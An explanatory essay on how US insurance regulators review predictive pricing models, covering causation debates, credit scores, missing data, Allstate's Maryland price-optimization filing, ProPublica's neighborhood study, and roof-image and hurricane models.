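The careful phrase about causation followed an argument over the white paper. In August 2019 Rich Piazza of Louisiana, who presented the drafts to the task force, said causality versus correlation was one of two major subjects in the comments, according to the NAIC's minutes. The October 2019 draft had regulators ask modelers to "go beyond correlation and document their basic, causal understanding" of how variables relate to risk.

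R Street pointed out that, by the draft's own account, this went well beyond Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12, the profession's standard on risk classification. It accepted that a model's predictions should bear some resemblance to their subject. But it argued that causality is notoriously hard to prove, and that requiring it could make modeling untenable. It wanted regulators to focus on the rates a model produces.

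NAMIC argued in March 2020 that courts applying the ban on unfair discrimination judge a rating factor by its predictive accuracy and have rejected a test of causal connection to losses. It also cited actuarial authorities who consider the line between causal and non-causal variables ambiguous. Finally, it argued that a new general standard needs formal rulemaking, and that an earlier NAIC committee on causation had left questions about discriminatory practices to legislatures.

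Age predicts car insurance claims because it is associated with inexperience and risk-taking, but it does not itself cause collisions. A strict causal test could therefore remove one of the most widely accepted variables in car insurance.

The regulators dropped the causal language in stages but continued to ask why a variable belongs in the price. By October 2019, item B.3.d referred to a "rational explanation." The June 2020 draft required the rating plan's narrative to describe a variable's "rational" relationship to cost, replacing "logical and intuitive" in an earlier version. R Street welcomed the change because a statistically sound variable may be counterintuitive. Under the best practices adopted in September 2020, reviewers determine whether inputs and rating factors "are related to the expected loss or expense differences in risk."

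The NAIC wanted explanations because correlations can arise by chance, and also because regulators have a problem when they can't explain a model's results to a consumer with no training in statistics.

"Rational" remained open to interpretation. In its comment letter *CASTF Regulatory Review of Predictive Models White Paper* (2019), the American Academy of Actuaries called the term less precise than "related to the expected loss" and questioned whether the difference was intentional. In a second letter, *CASTF Draft* (2020), the Academy proposed that a link to losses in historical data is itself a key rational relationship. On that reading, the evidence for the correlation is also the explanation, and B.3.d adds nothing to the statistical tests. The 2022 tree appendix suggests a different reading, since it treats the plot and the explanation as separate and allows for a variable that has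 a plot but no explanation.

Consumer advocates have focused instead on how prices affect people. In June 2020 the Center for Economic Justice called for a model law on algorithmic bias that would cover disparate impact, and for regular data on how consumers fare (CEJ, 2020). Regulators can measure these effects even if no one knows why a variable works.

The industry has not changed its position. In December 2025, NAMIC (2025) again objected to "new causation-based standards not contemplated by law," this time before a national council of state insurance legislators. NAMIC has the stronger legal argument on whether an insurer must prove a cause. But B.3.d does not require that proof, and a regulator who accepts predictive accuracy as the only test can still ask for a reason, because a reason helps show whether a correlation will last.

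### Credit-based insurance scores

A credit-based insurance score uses a person's credit report to predict insurance claims, as an ordinary credit score predicts missed payments. Insurers defend it as a strong predictor, but the reason it predicts claims is contested.

R Street's *Some States Jumping the Gun on Predictive Modeling Review*, written in late 2019, attributes the biggest improvement in car insurance in thirty years to variables based on credit information. In the 1980s, some states had as many as half their drivers in residual markets, the pools for people ordinary insurers turn away. By 2018, according to R Street, residual markets held less than 0.1% of the market in 34 states. Better prediction could well have caused this decline, since an insurer that can price a risky driver has less reason to refuse one. But other things also changed over those decades, and the figures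 don't separate their effects from that of credit scores.

An insurer that has to explain the score can do so in at least two ways. People who are careful with money may also be careful with cars, or people short of cash may file claims for losses that others would absorb. With a $500 deductible, a $700 dent brings a payout of only $200, which a driver with savings may not bother to claim. Either explanation would justify a higher price on cost grounds, since the insurer pays in both cases. But if carefulness is the reason, the score should also predict serious crashes, whereas if cash is the reason, the score's effect should be concentrated in small claims just above the deductible. Insurers have the data to check, but B.3.d does not require them to.

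The choice between these accounts matters to people who aren't actuaries. In *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices*, the sociologist Barbara Kiviat (2019) studied how state policymakers argued over credit scores in car insurance. Evidence that the scores predicted claims wasn't enough for the policymakers. They wanted to know why, partly to judge whether the people paying more deserved to, and they were troubled that illness or a lost job could lower a score. The NAIC's minutes record that Kiviat spoke to the regulators' book club in June 2019 about Americans' views on the fair use of personal data.

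At a May 2020 meeting recorded by the NAIC, Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada reported that his state had requested a moratorium on credit-based scores that had worsened because of COVID-19. An APCIA representative replied that many states already required exceptions. Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice answered that these laws did little good because consumers didn't know how to use them.

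Fairness aside, the episode gives actuaries a reason to ask why credit scores predict claims. The models had learned from years in which damaged credit usually had causes other than layoffs. If the score works because it reflects carefulness, a sudden wave of layoffs makes it a worse predictor, because many careful people now have bad scores. If it works because it reflects a shortage of cash, it may predict as well as before. Actuaries can't tell from the old data which will happen without asking why the correlation exists.

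A score also makes the explanation easier than it should be. Its designers built it to rank customers by expected claims, so a plot of losses against the score will nearly always show the expected trend, and one sentence can explain dozens of facts from the credit report. Under the NAIC's tree appendix, the reviewer obtains a list of the variables in a score and examines the score like the main model, though an earlier approval can shorten the work. Some states had gone further before the white paper was finished. According to R Street, Washington was asking for all the formulas and rating factors in credit models, and Maine was asking for details that insurers had never disclosed. R Street considered these demands an improper change of policy without a new law or rule, but they were detailed enough for a reviewer to check whether there was a reason for each variable.

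### Customers with no data

An insurer that uses a variable must also choose, and separately justify, a factor for customers whose value for that variable is unknown. According to the NAIC's minutes of the August 2025 meeting, Stolyarov recalled an early credit-based plan that assigned a factor of 0.95 to customers without a foreclosure, 1.10 to customers with one and 5.0 to customers with missing information.

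Every customer with missing information either has had a foreclosure or hasn't. If 5% of them had one, their average factor would be 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 1.10 = 0.9575. Even if all of them had one, it would be only 1.10. To justify a factor of 5.0, the insurer would need evidence that missing information is a sign of some other, much larger risk.

Missing data can be informative. Roosevelt Mosley, the consulting actuary who spoke at the August meeting at APCIA's request, gave the example of old vehicles, for which data are often unavailable. Customers with missing data then differ from the rest, so it makes sense to put them in a separate category. When data are missing randomly, he said, insurers commonly use the weighted average of the known categories. For some variables they give the customer the benefit of the doubt, for instance by treating missing violation data as no violations.

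Other gaps in the data give an insurer no information about the customer. By November, according to the NAIC's minutes, Michael McKenney of Pennsylvania had seen filings in which customers counted as "unknown" because the data vendor's system was down when queried. Insurers defended "unknown" as a valid class of risk. A misspelled name or one wrong character in a 17-digit string could also put a customer in that class. No rational explanation connects a vendor's outage to a driver's accidents. In another Pennsylvania filing, the vendor could not supply a score for 45% of the policies, and the insurer still proposed to use the score.

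Pennsylvania's treatment of missing data depends on how many customers are affected. The insurer does not have to act if there are few, and the variable is invalid if there are very many. In between, the insurer either asks customers for the information or tells them what is missing so that they can supply it. A draft Pennsylvania regulation set the lower threshold at 2.5% and let the insurer charge the rate for "missing" until the customer replied. Some variables, such as territory, could not have an "unknown" level. Where an unknown level was legitimate, the insurer would use the weighted average, unless the lack of information itself defined a valid class.

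Mosley doubted that asking customers would work as well as it sounds. Notices cost money, people may not know the answer, and some will give a false one to lower their premium, for example about miles driven. McKenney replied that an insurer can ask for a photograph of the odometer. Richie Frederick of Florida thought it unworkable to question every consumer about every data element, and preferred to challenge individual filings. A premium can also jump when a vendor adds a customer to its database between renewals, even though nothing about the customer has changed. Mosley considered the new price more accurate and suggested capping the increase.

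The task force adopted no common rule in November. Julie Lederer of Missouri thought the members were highly unlikely to agree on one, and APCIA's representative warned against writing rules for extreme cases. Stolyarov argued that the existing ban on unfair discrimination was enough if regulators applied it, even though its wording dated from 1971, when most information came directly from the policyholder. The discussion moved to the task force's monthly meetings on rate filings.

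Michael DeLong of the Consumer Federation of America pointed out in August that people can obtain their credit reports and correct mistakes. For most other variables, such as a wildfire score, they have no way to do this. The NAIC's tree appendix includes a level 1 item on how consumers can verify outside data and correct errors, but guidance for reviewers does not give them a right to a correction.

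### Whether any correlation can have a reason

A determined insurer could probably write a reasonable explanation for almost any correlation. For example, if customers who pay monthly have more claims than those who pay annually, the insurer can write that they are short of cash and file claims for small losses. If they have fewer, it can write that people who budget by the month are careful. Either explanation would look acceptable under B.3.d. But if the insurer could have explained either result, its explanation is not evidence that the relationship is real.

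Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas generalize this worry in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). A model can be too complicated to follow, or it can be easy to follow and still rest on relationships that make no sense. A description of the model helps with the first problem. With the second, people fall back on intuition, so they may accept a bad variable, including a proxy for a protected trait, because it has a plausible explanation, and reject a sound one because nobody has thought of an explanation for it. Selbst and Barocas recommend looking beyond the model to records of how its developers built it and why they made their choices.

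Such records would help because the timing of an explanation affects how much it supports a variable. Suppose an insurer tests 1,000 variables, of which 10 really predict losses, with a test that catches all 10 and wrongly passes 1% of the others. About 20 variables pass, and half of them are flukes. Now suppose the insurer first selects 20 variables for which it can state a mechanism, and 10 of those are real. The same test passes those 10 and, on average, 0.1 flukes. A passing result is therefore much more believable when the insurer had a reason for the variable before testing it. If the insurer instead writes an explanation after a variable happens to pass, the chance that the variable really predicts losses is still about one in two.

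The NAIC's appendix partly covers this. Its items include how the insurer chose its candidate variables, and they require the plots to match the expected direction. But the insurer doesn't have to record that direction before fitting the model, so it can take the direction from the plot. A dated list of candidate variables, with the expected direction and a sentence of reasoning for each, would take little work and be hard to fake later.

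Some variables are difficult to defend even when the insurer writes the reason after the fact. The NAIC gives the example of an insurer that uses data on murder or theft to predict wind damage. "Vendor system down" and the foreclosure factor of 5.0 are real cases. Statistical software would not have flagged the words "vendor system down" as odd, but a person who has to justify them in writing will notice.

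An analyst might still defend the theft data by arguing that neighborhoods with more theft have older roofs. The reviewer can check this claim because insurers usually know the age of a roof and can compare houses whose roofs are equally old. If theft predicts wind damage just as well among those houses, the explanation is wrong, and the insurer has to find a better one or defend a variable it cannot explain.

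## Reproducing a price from the filing, and what outsiders have found

To know what a particular customer will pay, a reviewer needs the whole calculation, from the facts about the customer to the premium. Accepting the reason for every variable in the model is not enough. NAIC guidance covers how much of that calculation an insurer should document. Some of the documents become public, and journalists have used them to find pricing practices that customers could not have seen on their bills.

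### Calculating a price by hand

Three items in the NAIC's 2022 appendix on tree ensembles deal with reproducing a price. Under B.4.f (level 2), the insurer supplies 5 to 10 sample records with their inputs and outputs, and explains how to get the outputs from the inputs. Under C.7.g (level 3), the insurer provides a way to calculate the rate for any consumer, ideally a spreadsheet in which the reviewer can change the inputs. Under C.9.d (level 1), the insurer provides documentation complete enough to reproduce a rate for "any theoretical risk," meaning any possible customer. This can be diagrams of all the trees, if-else rules, or a table of every possible combination of characteristics and its prediction.

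A model with two trees is small enough to write out in full. Suppose an insurer uses gradient boosting to predict a driver's yearly claims cost. Every customer starts at 6.00, each tree adds or subtracts a correction, and the exponential function turns the sum into dollars. The if-else rules are:

Tree 1 adds 0.50 for a driver under 25 whose car is worth more than $30,000, adds 0.30 for any other driver under 25, and subtracts 0.05 for drivers 25 or older.

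For a car kept in the city, Tree 2 adds 0.20 if the driver is under 25 and 0.10 otherwise. For a car kept elsewhere, it subtracts 0.10.

For a 22-year-old in the city with a $35,000 car, the sum is 6.00 + 0.50 + 0.20 = 6.70, and e^6.70 is $812.41. The full table has only six rows, because the car's value makes no difference for older drivers:

| Driver | Car value | Territory | Sum | Predicted cost |
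|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | Over $30,000 | City | 6.70 | $812.41 |
| Under 25 | Over $30,000 | Elsewhere | 6.40 | $601.85 |
| Under 25 | $30,000 or less | City | 6.50 | $665.14 |
| Under 25 | $30,000 or less | Elsewhere | 6.20 | $492.75 |
| 25 or over | Any | City | 6.05 | $424.11 |
| 25 or over | Any | Elsewhere | 5.85 | $347.23 |

Readers can use the sample records to check that they have understood the rules. Someone who averaged the two corrections, as in a random forest, instead of adding them would get a sum of 6.35 and a cost of $572.49, and would see the mistake when the sample record showed $812.41. The exact wording of the rules also matters. If the first rule read "$30,000 or more," the cost for a young city driver whose car was worth exactly $30,000 would be $147.27 higher.

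Anyone can reproduce every price in this model, even though it has no single relativity for age.

### When the table grows too long

A table of prices for every combination of 20 variables with 10 levels each would need 10^20 rows. A computer writing a billion rows a second would take more than 3,000 years to produce it. A GLM with the same variables and no interactions needs only 200 relativities and a base price. In July 2025 APCIA, the insurers' trade group, told the NAIC that such a table was no more feasible for trees or neural networks than for GLMs. That is correct, but a reader doesn't need one for a GLM, because they can multiply the base price by the relativities that apply.

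If-else rules grow much more slowly. A thousand trees of depth three contain at most 7,000 questions and 8,000 corrections. Pricing one customer means answering 3,000 of those questions, which is impractical by hand but takes a computer a fraction of a second, so the rules are useful mainly as a file that a computer can run. APCIA accepted that an insurer could show every tree, but asked what the NAIC would do with such lengthy documentation. One answer is that a reviewer could run the file on invented customers to look for strange prices. Ten sample records can confirm that the reviewer has understood the arithmetic, but the insurer picks them and has no reason to include customers whose prices look strange.

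The NAIC's later checklists give this documentation a lower priority. The June 2025 draft lists the complete rules for a tree ensemble as only "sometimes needed," and the October revision kept that label. The essential items include a diagram of the first tree in each model and worked prices for ten customers. A reviewer who received only those items could follow the ten worked prices but could not calculate the price for any other customer.

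Even with the full rules, a reviewer may be able to reproduce only the last part of a calculation. According to the 2022 appendix, a regulator can readily get the output of credit and telematics models, but not the input (telematics is data on how a person drives, collected by a phone or a device in the car). The regulator can check that a given score leads to the right factor, but not that the customer's record leads to that score. The vendor may also keep the formula secret. A neural network has no decision trees to draw, so reproducing its output requires a copy of the network itself.

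### Versions and refiling

An examiner can reproduce an old price only with the version of the model that produced it. Suppose an insurer refits its model every spring, and a customer disputes a bill from two years ago. If today's model gives $940 and the bill was for $1,010, the examiner can't tell whether the insurer made a mistake or the model changed. The NAIC's appendix therefore calls for a record of versions and for control over changes and access to the model. At level 3, a reviewer can also ask which version of the modeling software the insurer used, since an update may change the results.

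Rate laws apply to prices, so whether an insurer must file a change depends mainly on whether the change alters the rating plan. If refitting a model moves a relativity from 1.60 to 1.55, the insurer must file the new rate under the state's usual timing rule. Making the program faster without changing any price does not create a new rate. An individual premium can also change without a filing, for example when a driver turns 25, because the insurer is applying the same rule to a new fact. In a state that requires filing, an insurer therefore can't automatically retrain a model on each week's claims and reprice customers as it goes. US regulators can, by contrast, approve some planned changes to medical software in advance.

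Insurers often record a customer's previous insurer, or a past lapse in coverage, when the policy begins and never update it. A customer could therefore still be paying a higher premium because of a lapse that ended ten years ago. Under item C.7.f, the reviewer can ask how the insurer treats these "static" characteristics.

Whether a changed model counts as "new" or a "refresh" affects how closely the state reviews it. Refitting the same model to two more years of claims is a refresh, while adding a variable or replacing a GLM with trees makes the model new. NAMIC, the mutual insurers' association, asked for a clearer boundary because modelers can adjust so many parts of a model. The NAIC's October 2025 definition gives the model type and error distribution as examples of assumptions a refresh must keep, but it doesn't mention tree depth. An insurer that raised the maximum depth from three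 to six could change many prices while keeping the same data, variables and type of model.

### Who pays more under a new plan

The dislocation analysis, also called a disruption analysis, is item C.7.d in the appendix, at level 2. It covers the whole range of premium changes because the average is not very informative. If half of an insurer's customers pay $200 more and the other half pay $200 less, the average change is zero. The analysis should also contain enough information to explain the changes to individual customers.

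Insurers often phase in large increases. Suppose a customer pays $1,000, a new model indicates $1,500, and the insurer caps increases at 10% a year. The customer pays $1,100, then $1,210, $1,331 and $1,464, and reaches $1,500 at the fifth renewal. Without a similar discount, a new customer with the same risk pays $1,500 from the start. The NAIC cautions that some states may consider such measures unfairly discriminatory if they substantially weaken the connection between premiums and expected costs. A uniform cap at least gives all existing customers the same limit, whereas Allstate proposed limits in Maryland that differed from customer to customer.

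### Allstate's Maryland filing

In 2013 Allstate told Maryland's regulators that, according to its new risk model, nearly all of its about 93,000 car insurance customers in the state were paying outdated prices. It proposed moving them gradually toward the new prices with a factor called Complementary Group Rating (CGR). The factor's values ranged from 0.1066 to 9.3823 and filled a 1,101-page table. Allstate based CGR partly on "retention models," which estimate how likely a customer is to stay after a price change.

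Regulators asked for more information, and in 2014 Allstate supplied the proposed price for each of 92,792 policyholders. Journalists from Consumer Reports and The Markup, a technology news outlet, found the data on the state's public filing site years later. The Markup's *How We Analyzed Allstate's Car Insurance Algorithm* (2020) describes their method. For each policy they had three six-month premiums: the current one, the one the new risk model indicated, and the one Allstate had selected. They also had the sex and birth date of the oldest driver, the zip code, and the number of years with a previous insurer. After removing 70 policies that they could not match to census data, they had 92,722.

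The journalists first fitted a regression that predicted the selected premium from the other two premiums. It worked for almost all customers. The exceptions formed one cluster, and all of them faced increases above 9.5%. The journalists then sorted the customers into three groups. About 52.5% would have seen a decrease or no change, with no discount above half a percent. Another 45.5% would have seen increases of up to about 5%. The remaining 1,831 customers, or 2%, would have paid between 9.5% and 20% more.

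To find out what separated the groups, the journalists trained a decision tree on 80% of the policies and tested it on the rest. It put 99.69% of the test policies in the right group. High overall accuracy was easy to reach because so few customers faced large increases, but the tree also found 356 of the 366 large increases in the test data. The main pattern was that customers faced a large increase if they already paid more than $1,883.97 for six months and the risk model indicated an increase of at least $381. However, 200 customers met both conditions and would still have paid only about 5% more.

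One 32-year-old man paid Allstate $2,617.42, and another in the same county paid $814.48. The risk model indicated an increase of about 22% for each, but Allstate proposed to raise the first man's premium by 20% and the second man's by 4.8%.

Both men would have paid less than the premium indicated by Allstate's own estimate of their risk, but the first would have paid about 1% less and the second 14% less. By Allstate's own figures, the customers it was overcharging were those due a decrease. The median decrease due was $150.04, but the median discount Allstate proposed was $1.92. One customer who paid $6,149.75 and should have paid $1,795.52 would have saved $5.83. The Markup's *Suckers List* (2020) estimated the lost discounts at more than $10.5 million in the first six months.

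A standard disruption analysis would have made the plan look like a small change, because about 98% of customers would have seen their premiums change by roughly 5% or less. The unfairness appears only when someone compares each customer's proposed price with the indicated price. The Markup could make that comparison because Maryland had asked for both prices.

The journalists also found that men, drivers aged 41 to 62, and people in zip codes at least 75% nonwhite were overrepresented among customers with large increases. Their phrase "suckers list" implies that Allstate was targeting people who would put up with a higher price. The pattern is consistent with such targeting, and the retention models used the current premium as an input, but the journalists could not run those models to see why each customer received a particular increase.

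Allstate declined to answer detailed questions and raised no specific objection to the statistics. It said that its plans comply with state law and that the Maryland proposal aimed to minimize disruption and offer competitive prices. It also called the reporting misleading because the plan never took effect. Anyone can rerun the analysis with the data and code in The Markup's public repository, *investigation allstates algorithm*.

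In May 2014 Maryland's regulator, Geoffrey Cabin, rejected Allstate's plan because it did not limit increases equally for customers with the same risk, which he could do without establishing a motive. Allstate then withdrew the filing, and the public record lists it as "withdrawn" and omits the rejection letter. The Markup had to ask for the letter twice, and the first time the state said it didn't exist. In February 2015 Allstate told Louisiana's regulators that no state had disapproved its new model or CGR.

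### Price optimization and the states' response

Critics called Allstate's approach price optimization, which means setting prices partly by how much customers will tolerate before they leave. If two drivers each cost $900 to insure, but only one compares prices at renewal, an insurer can keep that driver at $1,000 and raise the other to $1,100. In a 2013 survey by Earnix, a company that sells price optimization software, 45% of 73 executives and pricing professionals at large North American insurers said their companies used price optimization, and another 29% said their companies planned to.

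According to The Markup, a 2015 NAIC white paper found no agreed definition of price optimization, but concluded that many practices under that name could lead insurers to charge different prices to customers with similar risks. The NAIC suggested that commissioners issue guidance against adjusting an individual's price for retention. By February 2020, at least 18 states and Washington, D.C., had issued public statements prohibiting price optimization. In *CR letter calling on state insurance commissioners to condemn "price optimization"*, Consumer Reports urged the remaining states to oppose the practice publicly.

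States reached different decisions on Allstate's plans. Georgia rejected one in 2019. Florida said it intended to reject another as unfairly discriminatory, and Allstate withdrew it. The Markup found ten states where Allstate's existing plans mentioned a retention model. Only Arkansas would answer questions about why it permitted one. Its spokesperson said state law bans only discrimination based in part on race, color, creed or national origin.

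Allstate argued that CGR replaced an ad hoc practice with a consistent mathematical one. This argument has some merit, since insurers have long used judgment to smooth price changes. Allstate also told Georgia that regulators should approve the algorithm because they had already approved the variables in it. But approval of the variables doesn't resolve the legal problem, because an insurer can use a driver's age to predict accidents or to predict whether the driver will shop around, and only the first prediction concerns cost. Rich Piazza, Louisiana's chief actuary, said he objected less to the individual variables than to raising a premium because the customer was unlikely to leave.

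A reviewer who checks variables one at a time can miss this, so what the model predicts matters. The NAIC's 2025 checklists now list it as essential that the insurer explain what it is optimizing and whether the model considers anything besides differences in loss cost.

In a 2015 California class action, customers accused Farmers Insurance of using price optimization to overcharge long-standing policyholders. Farmers argued that nobody could sue it over increases the state had approved, and the two sides later settled. The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 Billion* (2022) reported a similar accusation against Allstate.

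### ProPublica's comparison of neighborhoods

In 2017 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, and Consumer Reports investigated whether drivers in minority neighborhoods paid more than the risk there justified. *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* describes how ProPublica obtained 30 million price quotes from a commercial provider and checked them against public filings where possible. ProPublica also asked all 50 states and Washington, D.C., for claims data by zip code, but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied any.

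To hold personal characteristics constant, ProPublica used quotes for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old teacher with a clean record and excellent credit. It compared her liability premium in each zip code with the average amount all insurers there had paid in liability claims per insured car. For each company, it fitted one curve relating premiums to losses in minority zip codes and another for the rest, then compared the average predicted premiums in the riskier areas. In Illinois, 33 of 34 companies charged over 10% more in minority zip codes, as did 9 of 18 in Texas and 8 of 21 in California.

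The chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry group, objected that ProPublica's study compared one driver's premium with the losses of everyone in her zip code. *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (Lynch, 2017) gives an example in which heavy drivers cost $200 a year to insure and light drivers cost $100. Everyone in one zip code is a heavy driver, and everyone in a minority zip code is a light driver. An insurer that would charge a heavy driver $200 in either area treats her equally. ProPublica's method would still show a disparity, because it would compare her $200 premium with losses of $200 in the first area and $100 in the second.

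The objection is sound, so ProPublica's ratios can't prove that any insurer broke the law. But the method would understate the disparity if drivers in the minority zip code were riskier than the teacher for personal reasons, such as worse driving records. Lynch's example is invented and doesn't show which case is more common.

He also pointed out that most of the state data did not account for how much coverage people bought. If people in poorer areas buy less, insurers pay out less after the same crash, and the area looks safer than it is. California's data did account for this, by capping every claim at the minimum coverage. Disparities were also less common there than in Illinois, as one would expect if differences in coverage explained part of the Illinois result. But California also regulates car insurance prices much more strictly, which could also explain the difference. The two organizations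 defended the study in Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017).

Public filings helped ProPublica with two questions it could not answer from the quotes. The first was whether an insurer's own losses might differ from the state average. Nationwide had included its internal loss figures in a 2015 California filing, and when ProPublica used them for a Nationwide subsidiary, the disparity rose from 14% to 21%. The second was how a disparity could arise under California's strict rules. The state lets insurers group zip codes that have too few claims for a reliable estimate, which could give a risky area the lower average of its neighbors. The companies with the highest ratios disclosed in their filings that they grouped zip codes this way.

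California's insurance department called the study's methodology flawed, according to an interview carried by the public broadcaster BTPM (2017). The department later ordered Nationwide and USAA to stop charging drivers in minority neighborhoods more than drivers with similar risks in mostly white ones, according to Consumer Watchdog's *California Dept. of Insurance Says It Has Stopped Overcharges Exposed by ProPublica*. Consumer Watchdog is an advocacy group whose founder wrote the California law in question.

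### What the public record leaves out

Both investigations depended on unusual disclosures. The journalists who studied Allstate reviewed hundreds of its filings and found customer-level prices in only one. Insurers sometimes withhold details of their algorithms from the public as trade secrets where a state's confidentiality rules allow it. When The Markup asked a Georgia official why the state had found Allstate's plan discriminatory, he said the law prevented him from being more specific.

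Insurers reasonably want secrecy, since a competitor could copy a model that took years to build. NAMIC told the NAIC in 2025 that Maine's statutes protect insurers' information well but that some other states' laws are weaker. Customer-level data could also compromise privacy, because a birth date, sex and zip code together are often enough to identify someone. But a state could publish a good deal without exposing the model or the customers. For Allstate's plan, a table of average proposed changes, grouped by current premium and indicated change, would have shown the main pattern.

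Regulators may not have the details either. Piazza told The Markup that insurers don't lie, but they disclose information only if a regulator asks the right questions. New Mexico officials did not know whether Allstate was using a retention model there, because the state had approved the filing without reviewing it, as it normally did.

Filings also describe the prices an insurer is supposed to charge, which may differ from the prices on its bills. Sometimes a company and its regulator even disagree about what the filed plan contains. In 2016 Allstate told Ohio that it was using its retention model in 23 states, including Nevada and West Virginia. Nevada officials said that, to the best of their knowledge, Allstate had never had such a model in their state, and West Virginia found no record of a filing containing one. Allstate insisted that both plans included it. The dispute does not prove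 that anyone paid an unfiled price. To check that, an examiner would need to recalculate a sample of actual bills from the filed plan.

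## Vendor models, catastrophe models and scores from aerial images

An examiner who recalculates a home insurance bill may find that one input is a roof score of 5, which only the outside vendor that produced it can explain. Insurers license these scores and catastrophe models because few of them own aerial photographs of every house in a state or employ people who can simulate hurricanes. Rating laws apply to insurers, so a regulator usually has to examine a vendor's model through the insurer that uses it.

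### Reviewing a model inside a model

The NAIC's 2022 appendix on tree ensembles has six items on sub-models, A.2.a to A.2.f, and all but the first are level 1. Under A.2.c, the insurer names the vendor, the sub-model and its version, and gives the reviewer a contact. The contact can be a filing specialist at the insurer who connects the regulator with an expert at the vendor.

Under A.2.b, the reviewer finds out whether the state has accepted the sub-model before, gets the tracking number of that filing and verifies that the model is the same. An earlier approval helps the reviewer decide where to look but does not guarantee a new one, because the law may have changed or later claims data may have contradicted the model. Under A.2.f, the insurer lists the variables in any score and the source of the data. The reviewer then examines the sub-model in the same way as the main model.

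This procedure saves work when many insurers license the same score, since one thorough review can serve all of them. But that review does not establish whether the score suits a particular insurer. A roof score developed on suburban houses in Texas may work badly for a company that mostly insures old farmhouses in Maine.

A reviewer can learn a lot from the list of variables for a credit score, which uses a few dozen recognizable facts, but much less from the list for a score based on a photograph. A color image of 500 by 500 pixels consists of 750,000 numbers, none of which means anything alone, and the insurer can truthfully answer A.2.f with "aerial image."

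### How a roof photograph changes a price

To build a roof score, a vendor trains a neural network on aerial images of roofs whose condition is known, then runs it on the houses an insurer wants to price. The insurer enters the score in its GLM as one rating variable and files a relativity for each level, so neural networks already affect filed prices. The property risk modeler ZestyAI sells one such score. Cape Analytics, which Moody's agreed to buy in 2025, sells another, and insurers have used it in rate filings in several states.

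The tests that an insurer files for its main model can miss serious errors in the score. Suppose houses with bad roofs cost 1.45 times as much to insure as houses with good ones. The network gives its worst score to 1,000 houses, but 100 of them have good roofs with dark stains that it mistook for damage. The average cost of the group, relative to a house with a good roof, is

0.9 × 1.45 + 0.1 × 1.00 = 1.405

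The GLM estimates a relativity of about 1.40, and the insurer files it. The group looks fine on a plot of predicted against actual losses, because 1.40 is close to its true average relativity. But each owner of a stained roof pays 40% too much, or $800 on a $2,000 premium, while the owners of bad roofs pay slightly too little. To find the misread roofs, somebody has to inspect a sample of houses and compare the roofs with their scores.

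In May 2025 ZestyAI announced that Connecticut's insurance department had put a model of this kind, Roof Quality, through a third-party actuarial review of its methodology, data integrity and compliance with regulations. The announcement circulated in two versions. According to ZestyAI's *Connecticut Insurance Department Green Lights AI-Powered Roof Quality Solution* (2025), the department "formally approved" the model for underwriting, meaning decisions about which houses to insure. According to Insurance Edge's *ZestyAI Gets the Green Light from Connecticut Insurance Dept* (2025), the model received "formal acknowledgement" for both rating and underwriting.

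The two phrases could describe different decisions. An approval suggests that the department judged the model against a legal standard, whereas an acknowledgement may mean only that it received and reviewed the documents. Both versions come from the company, which benefits if a review sounds like an endorsement. The announcement is reasonable evidence that a state can arrange an expert review of an image model, but it provides little evidence about how often the model is wrong about a roof.

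The Connecticut Insurance Department has addressed image errors in its guidance on nonrenewal, when an insurer declines to continue a policy. Its *Understanding How Insurance Companies Evaluate Roof Risk* (2026) explains that insurers typically use aerial images for screening and may send an inspector if an image raises a concern. In a March 2024 notice, the department told insurers not to drop a homeowner because an image showed cosmetic conditions such as natural discoloration or streaking. Insurers need evidence of damage or wear that makes a claim more likely.

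A Connecticut homeowner gets at least 60 days' written notice of nonrenewal, with a clear reason. The state's insurance department suggests that homeowners ask the insurer exactly what it found and send receipts for any repairs. It says many insurers will look at new information if an image is out of date.

These protections don't cover a homeowner whose policy renews at a higher price. She may never learn that a photograph caused the increase, so she has no reason to dispute it. California has a stronger rule for a related kind of score: since 2022, insurers have had to tell homeowners the wildfire risk score that affects their premium and let them appeal it.

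### What a catastrophe model calculates

A roof score adjusts one factor in the rating plan, but a catastrophe model can determine a large part of the premium. Insurers need these models because they can't reliably estimate the risk of rare disasters from their own claims. If a severe hurricane hits a town once a century, thirty years of claims data may not include one.

The vendor therefore simulates many possible storms. For each one, the model estimates how often it should occur, how strong the wind would be at each house, how much damage that wind would do to that type of building, and how much of the damage the policy would cover. The average annual loss for a house is the sum over all storms:

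average annual loss = Σ (yearly frequency of storm i) × (insured loss from storm i)

With only three possible storms, the calculation might be

0.01 × $100,000 + 0.04 × $20,000 + 0.10 × $2,000 = $2,000

The person who runs the model chooses some of its settings. One sets hurricane frequency, using either the average over the whole historical record (the long-term view) or an estimate for the next few years (the short-term view). If the short-term view made every storm in the example 20% more frequent, the average annual loss would be $2,400. Other settings determine whether the model includes storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore, and demand surge, the rise in repair costs when thousands of houses need work at once. Two insurers can license the same version of a model and get different results for the same house, so under A.2.d the insurer identifies the settings as well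 as the vendor.

Item A.2.e guards against charging twice for the same storms. Suppose an insurer's past claims average $900 per house per year, of which $200 came from hail and thunderstorms. It licenses a storm model that estimates the long-run cost of those storms at $250. The correct total is $900 − $200 + $250 = $950. If the insurer forgets to remove the old storm claims, it gets $1,150, which is 21% too high, even though the claims data and the storm model are both sound.

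### Florida's inspections of hurricane models

These items help a reviewer check how an insurer used a catastrophe model, but a state insurance department would still need meteorologists and engineers to judge the model itself. Florida created a separate body for that purpose, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, in 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers. Under *Fla. Stat. 627.0628*, the commission is a panel of experts that sets standards for hurricane models, partly to resolve conflicts among actuaries. Its members include the state's insurance consumer advocate, the president of the state-backed home insurer Citizens, and the chief operating officer of the state's hurricane catastrophe fund.

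The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology publishes its requirements in documents such as the *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025). The standards cover general matters, meteorology, statistics, the vulnerability of buildings, actuarial calculations and computing. Some concern a model's parts and others its behavior.

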